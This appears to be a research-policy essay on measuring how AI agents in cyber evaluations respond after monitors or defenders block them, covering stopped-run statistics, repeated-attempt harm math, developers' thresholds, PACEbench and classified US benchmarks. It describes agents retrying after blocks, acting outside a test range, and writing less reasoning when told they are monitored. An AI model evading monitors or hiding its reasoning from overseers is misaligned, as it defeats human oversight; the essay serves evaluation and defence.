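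Ending the run avoids that confusion but leaves gaps in the data, because a monitor that steps in early enough to prevent harm often does so before the attempt's outcome is clear. Suppose a simulated defender blocks an agent in 20 runs. The agent gives up in eight, finds another route inside the range in six, and starts to act outside the range in the other six, which the monitor ends. A tester who discards the stopped runs will report that the agent adapted in 6 of 14, or 43%. Counting them as failures gives 30%, and counting them as changes of strategy gives 60%. As with refusals, how the tester counts these runs affects the result more than most differences between models do. Stopped runs also affect comparisons between models, because a model that tends to stay within its limits will have fewer of them than an equally skilled one that doesn't.

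An agent may also change its behaviour because it knows it is being monitored. 凤凰网科技 reports that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching. Researchers rely on that reasoning to judge whether an agent understood a block, so telling agents about the monitor could remove some of the evidence the test was meant to collect.

False alarms can also bias a result if testers end a run at every alert. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that are a legitimate part of a cyber evaluation, because the tools can't distinguish a simulated target from a real one without information about how the test works. Suppose a much better monitor caught every real problem and wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary runs. If one run in 10,000 contained a real problem, about 100 of every 101 alerts would still be false, so most of the discarded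 runs would be good data. They would probably include many of the runs in which the agent changed its strategy, because an agent that tries something unexpected after a block is more likely to set off the monitor than one that repeats itself or stops.

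## Should it be measured separately, and what do red-team protocols and safety frameworks ask for?

There are good reasons to measure adaptation to monitoring separately, particularly for developers who rely on monitors, even though evaluators already have success rates and stealth scores. But the cyber thresholds that large developers had published by January 2026 don't require a separate measure.

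### Real targets respond

A company under attack can lock accounts, disconnect machines and call in help, so a test on a network that does none of this may misrepresent how an attack would go. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber ranges may fail to capture real conditions because they have no defenders. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, complained in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that evaluators are testing only "bare bones fundamentals". He wants tests in environments that resemble real production systems, with a record of how much effort or money an attack takes. Armadin would profit from demand for such tests, but his complaint matches what AISI has said about its own ranges.

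These arguments all support a more realistic test, which is different from a measure of how the agent responds to a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had a live defender, but its flag counts didn't show whether an attacker had changed its plan. Justifying a separate measure also requires arguing that the overall success rate leaves out something people need to know.

Suppose a defender detects an agent in a share $d$ of runs. If the agent succeeds at rate $u$ when undetected and at rate $v$ when detected, its overall success rate is

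$$S = (1-d)\,u + d\,v.$$

Suppose a defender detects each of two models in half of its runs. Model A succeeds in 80% of its undetected runs and none of its detected ones, while Model B succeeds in 40% of both, so each has an overall success rate of 40%. If the defender then buys better sensors and detection rises to 90%, Model A's success rate falls to 8% but Model B's stays at 40%. The defender would have done better against Model B by spending the money on removing intruders faster.

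Dawson and Wood made a similar argument about stealth when they separated clean solves from reckless ones. Extending it to adaptation is an inference from their work. The example is also deliberately simple. In practice, the runs where a defender catches an agent may be ones that were already going badly, so a low $v$ would not prove that the agent responds poorly to detection.

### After the first block

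Developers have a stronger reason to want the measure. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they track how accurate their detection systems are, how complex attacks are becoming, and how often interventions block malicious requests. Developers also need to know what an agent does after it is blocked, because many monitors block a single action and let the episode continue.

Let $q_i$ be the probability that a monitor blocks an agent's $i$-th harmful attempt, given that it blocked all the earlier ones. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

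$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k.$$

Suppose the monitor blocks 95% of first attempts. If the agent stops after a block, the chance of harm is 5%. If it makes up to five more attempts that are just as easy to catch, the chance rises to 26%. If it learns enough from the first block that the monitor catches only 80% of the later attempts, the chance is 69%. A developer who tested the monitor only on first attempts would report a 95% block rate in all three cases.

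This calculation is inferred from the Forum's list of metrics. It assumes that the developer lets the agent continue after a block. A developer who ends every episode at the first block needs only the first figure, but will also end a lot of harmless work if the monitor raises false alarms.

Ritika Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If that is right, developers may have a more urgent problem than the one in this calculation. A developer whose monitor misses most harmful actions should probably improve detection before studying what agents do after they are detected.

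### The case against

Adapting to a monitor might just be part of planning well, in which case a good general test would predict it and a separate test would be redundant. This exact objection doesn't appear in the studies described so far, but some of their results fit it. In *CyberPersistBench*, switching on security controls lowered every agent's score but barely changed the ranking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success at attack puzzles.

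Irregular's flat Evasion score is evidence against this objection, though it concerns stealth. The better reply is that establishing a correlation between two quantities requires measuring both. If the objection is right, testers could drop the measure, but only after using it on a reasonable number of models. The objection also applies only to capability. A model's planning skill doesn't determine whether it will stop, ask or press on when a developer's monitor blocks an action.

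Sperisen and colleagues also noted that results depend on how good the defender is. Testers can reduce this problem by using fixed controls that refuse the same actions for every model, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. The existing alternatives have this problem too. Several developers define dangerous capability partly as the ability to attack "hardened" targets but don't specify the defences, and the Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what good security practice is.

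Cost is a serious objection, which Sperisen and colleagues also raised. Comparing two groups of runs, with and without a detection signal, would cost roughly $31,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Measuring adaptation in the strict sense requires a third group, in which the agent meets an ordinary fault instead of a block, and that brings the total to about $47,000. A frontier developer can afford this, but many academic groups can't. Branching would reduce the cost, as would rereading trajectories that testers already have, although most of those contain few blocks.

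The hardest objection to answer is that a published test could become training material. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. If a developer can do that with capture-the-flag tasks, it could presumably do the same with a public range where the agent's score depends on recovering from detection. That would produce a model better at getting past monitors, which is worse than an inflated score on a coding test.

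Testers can keep the tasks private and publish only the method and results. This makes accidental training on the tasks unlikely, although a developer could still build a similar range from the description. The risk is also smaller for tests of propensity, because training an office agent to stop or ask after a refusal produces the behavior the developer wants, provided that the training carries over to refusals outside the test.

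On balance, the case for reporting the response to detection separately is clearer than the case for building a separate benchmark. The objections about cost and training are strongest against a new public range and much weaker against recording, in tests that already include blocks, when each block occurred and what the agent did next.

### What developers' thresholds cover

A frontier AI framework is a developer's plan for managing severe risks from its models. It usually includes capability thresholds, which describe the capabilities that would require the developer to add safeguards to a model or restrict its release. The Forum compiled its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026, and any member may have revised its wording since.

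| Developer | Cyber threshold, in outline | Does it refer to detection or defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value flaws and automate attacks on them | No |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect | Detection |
| Google DeepMind | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm | No |
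| Meta | Breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish, or exploiting critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them | Defenders, as people who patch flaws |
| Microsoft (highest level) | Helping a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or helping experts carry out new strategies against hardened targets | No |
| OpenAI ("High" and "Critical") | Automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets; at the higher level, devising and carrying out new ones from only a broad goal | No |

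None of the six thresholds refers to what a model does after it is blocked. Only Anthropic's mentions detection, and it lists hard-to-detect intrusions as one example among several, alongside complex malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. A model could therefore reach the threshold without being stealthy, and one that reached it through stealth might still respond badly once detected.

OpenAI's thresholds are harder to interpret. A model that can carry out an entire attack on a real hardened target would often have to deal with defenders, so the wording may imply adaptation. But a target can be hardened without anyone watching it, so a developer could reasonably count success on a range like Zero Energy as evidence towards the threshold, even though no security team was there to respond.

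The Forum's discussion of testing is more relevant. It describes a fully automated attacker as one that can plan, execute and adapt an attack without guidance, and it lists staying hidden among the skills that a cyber range can test. But its list of capabilities that would strongly suggest a model had crossed a threshold includes nothing about detection. That list covers planning an attack, finding unknown flaws, writing complex malware, gaining further privileges on a network, and attacking a hardened target autonomously.

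Developers can still test adaptation despite that omission. The Forum recommends basing decisions on the combined evidence from many evaluations, and says it is still unclear which combination is sufficient. It also recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test for skills that experts think currently hold attackers back. If getting caught is one of the main things that ends real attacks, the Forum's method would justify measuring what an agent does when it is caught, although the Forum doesn't draw this conclusion.

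The Forum's guidance on testing safeguards does cover what happens after a refusal. It suggests that evaluators repeat harmful requests, combine them with attempts to trick the model, and spread them over several turns. In those tests, however, the model refuses and the human evaluator changes strategy. A developer monitoring an agent needs to know about the reverse case, where a monitor blocks the agent and the agent decides what to do next.

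### Three tasks behind a firewall

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report includes PACEbench, a suite of 32 simulated environments. Three of them protect a vulnerable website with a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and refuses those that resemble attacks. Ten models attempted the suite, with five attempts at each task and up to 150 steps per attempt on the defended tasks. A refusal from the firewall is a detection signal, so these tasks can create the conditions needed to study adaptation.

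The scoring doesn't use it. A task counts as solved if any of the five attempts finds the flag, and the overall score is

$$0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D,$$

where $A$ to $D$ are the shares of tasks solved with a single weak machine, with several machines, with a chain of machines, and behind a firewall. Taking the best of five attempts also rewards luck, whatever the agent did after a refusal. No person or agent was defending the website, so nothing investigated the attacker or changed the defences during a run.

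The results for the defended tasks are also inconsistent. Liu, Yu and colleagues write that no model solved any of them, but their results table lists a score of 0.333, or one task in three, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. The published totals include those points. Without them, Sonnet 4.5's leading score would drop from 0.335 to about 0.27, though it would still be first. All three models are now about a year old, so neither version is much use for judging current agents.

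The agents' instructions limit what the trajectories can show. An agent that was stuck had to say so, analyse why, and propose a new strategy. It was not allowed to stop, which suits a test of capability but rules out one of the main responses to a block. An agent that changes its plan may also be following the instructions rather than reacting to the firewall. On a separate set of attack puzzles, Liu, Yu and colleagues report that, despite good general reasoning, agents typically succeeded at the first try or not at all, and failed to debug or change strategy after an ordinary error.

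The same report describes an exercise with an active opponent. An attacking agent gets up to 30 turns to break into a website and writes a report on any weakness it exploits. A defending agent uses the attacker's report to patch the code, and the attack is repeated. The defence succeeds only if the attack fails and the website still works, a check missing from the flag counts in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Because the defender works between attacks, the exercise measures how well an agent can repair a system, not how an intruder responds to being caught.

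### What a red-team protocol specifies

In ordinary computer security, a red team plays the attacker against an organisation and its defenders. AI developers also use the term for a different exercise, which the Forum describes as security experts probing a model to find out what harmful work it will do, relying more on their own creativity than on a fixed list of tasks. This kind of exercise may involve no network or defender, so a developer's statement that a red team tested its model does not establish whether anything ever detected or blocked the model.

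The Forum describes testing at three stages: before the developer adds safeguards, to find the model's greatest capability; after it adds them, to see how much they help; and as close to release as possible. It recommends that red teams attack safeguards on the system as users will receive it. A developer that wants to know how its own agent will adapt to a monitor has to test the version it plans to use.

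**Duration.** The Forum recommends no minimum. Irregular's clients typically expect results within three days, and a single run can take most of that time. GPT-6 Astra, the slower of the two models that solved the Zero Energy range, took a median of 42.6 hours. Testers could do many such runs at once, but they would have little time to read them or repeat any that went wrong. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents, and found gaps in it.

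**Roles.** The Forum asks for testers who have both red-team experience and knowledge of the field. It also sees advantages in using outside firms, which have tested models from several developers. It does not discuss who should play the defender, monitor the agent for safety, or reply if the agent asks for permission. These roles can conflict, and may have done so in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* when the operator told a paused attacker to continue.

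**Stopping rules.** The Forum doesn't set stopping rules either, and testers have stopped runs for different reasons. AISI ended all its runs in July to prevent further harm. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the testers ended one session because the attacker had stopped making progress. Stopping for lack of progress saves money, but it can cut off an agent that would have found another route, and so understate how long the agent would have persisted after a block. Safety stops have to take priority over measurement, so it is especially important to report how many runs ended that way.

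**Disclosure.** Every Forum member has published a framework, and the Forum lists dozens of public documents on cyber evaluations. It also calls for shared red-teaming methods and warns that results are hard to compare because developers use different tools and prompts to draw out a model's abilities. A result about adaptation would need at least as much detail about methods, since it depends on what the defender did and how the testers counted stopped runs. The US government, however, has moved towards publishing less.

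### Classified benchmarks

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The section of the order that sets out these measures cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

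The government finished the voluntary framework by August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Such a restriction could affect AISI, which depends on early access to American models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy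 Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

The public may also have lost a source of test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that evaluates frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, although it was expected to continue testing internally. Senator Ted Budd raised these reports with the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026). His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives part of his case, that CAISI helps identify vulnerabilities and risks in Chinese models.

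The executive order doesn't explain why the benchmarks must be secret, but secrecy would keep developers from training on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. In a test of adaptation, it would also protect the defender. A government could build a range that uses its own agencies' detection methods and see whether a model gets past them, without revealing those methods to real attackers. It could hardly publish the successful trajectories, because they would amount to instructions for evading detection.

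Critics have mostly focused on accountability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes that the order doesn't specify what factors will determine the threshold or how much the public will learn about them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that people can't easily contest a decision whose basis they can't see. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the government's export controls on Anthropic's Fable, which it says rested on verbal evidence, with no expert-led evaluation reported.

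Secrecy also creates a measurement problem that these critics don't discuss. Outsiders can't tell whether the classified benchmark includes a defender. If it doesn't, the NSA could clear a model that recovers unusually well from detection, and nobody outside would know that this ability hadn't been tested. If it does, the result will depend on choices such as whether a run stopped by a safety monitor counts as a failure, and other researchers won't be able to object to those choices.

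Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports that the White House excluded open-weight models from the voluntary tests, a gap that neither secrecy nor openness would fix. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor it or stop an episode. The target's defenders may then be the only people who can block it, so its response to them matters more than that of a model its developer can switch off.

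*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on data available nowhere else. A tester can in principle hide its tasks this way and still publish the rules for scoring them, rather than publishing or classifying everything. Irregular already keeps its challenges private and publishes average scores, but its Evasion results show that an average reveals little without such rules.
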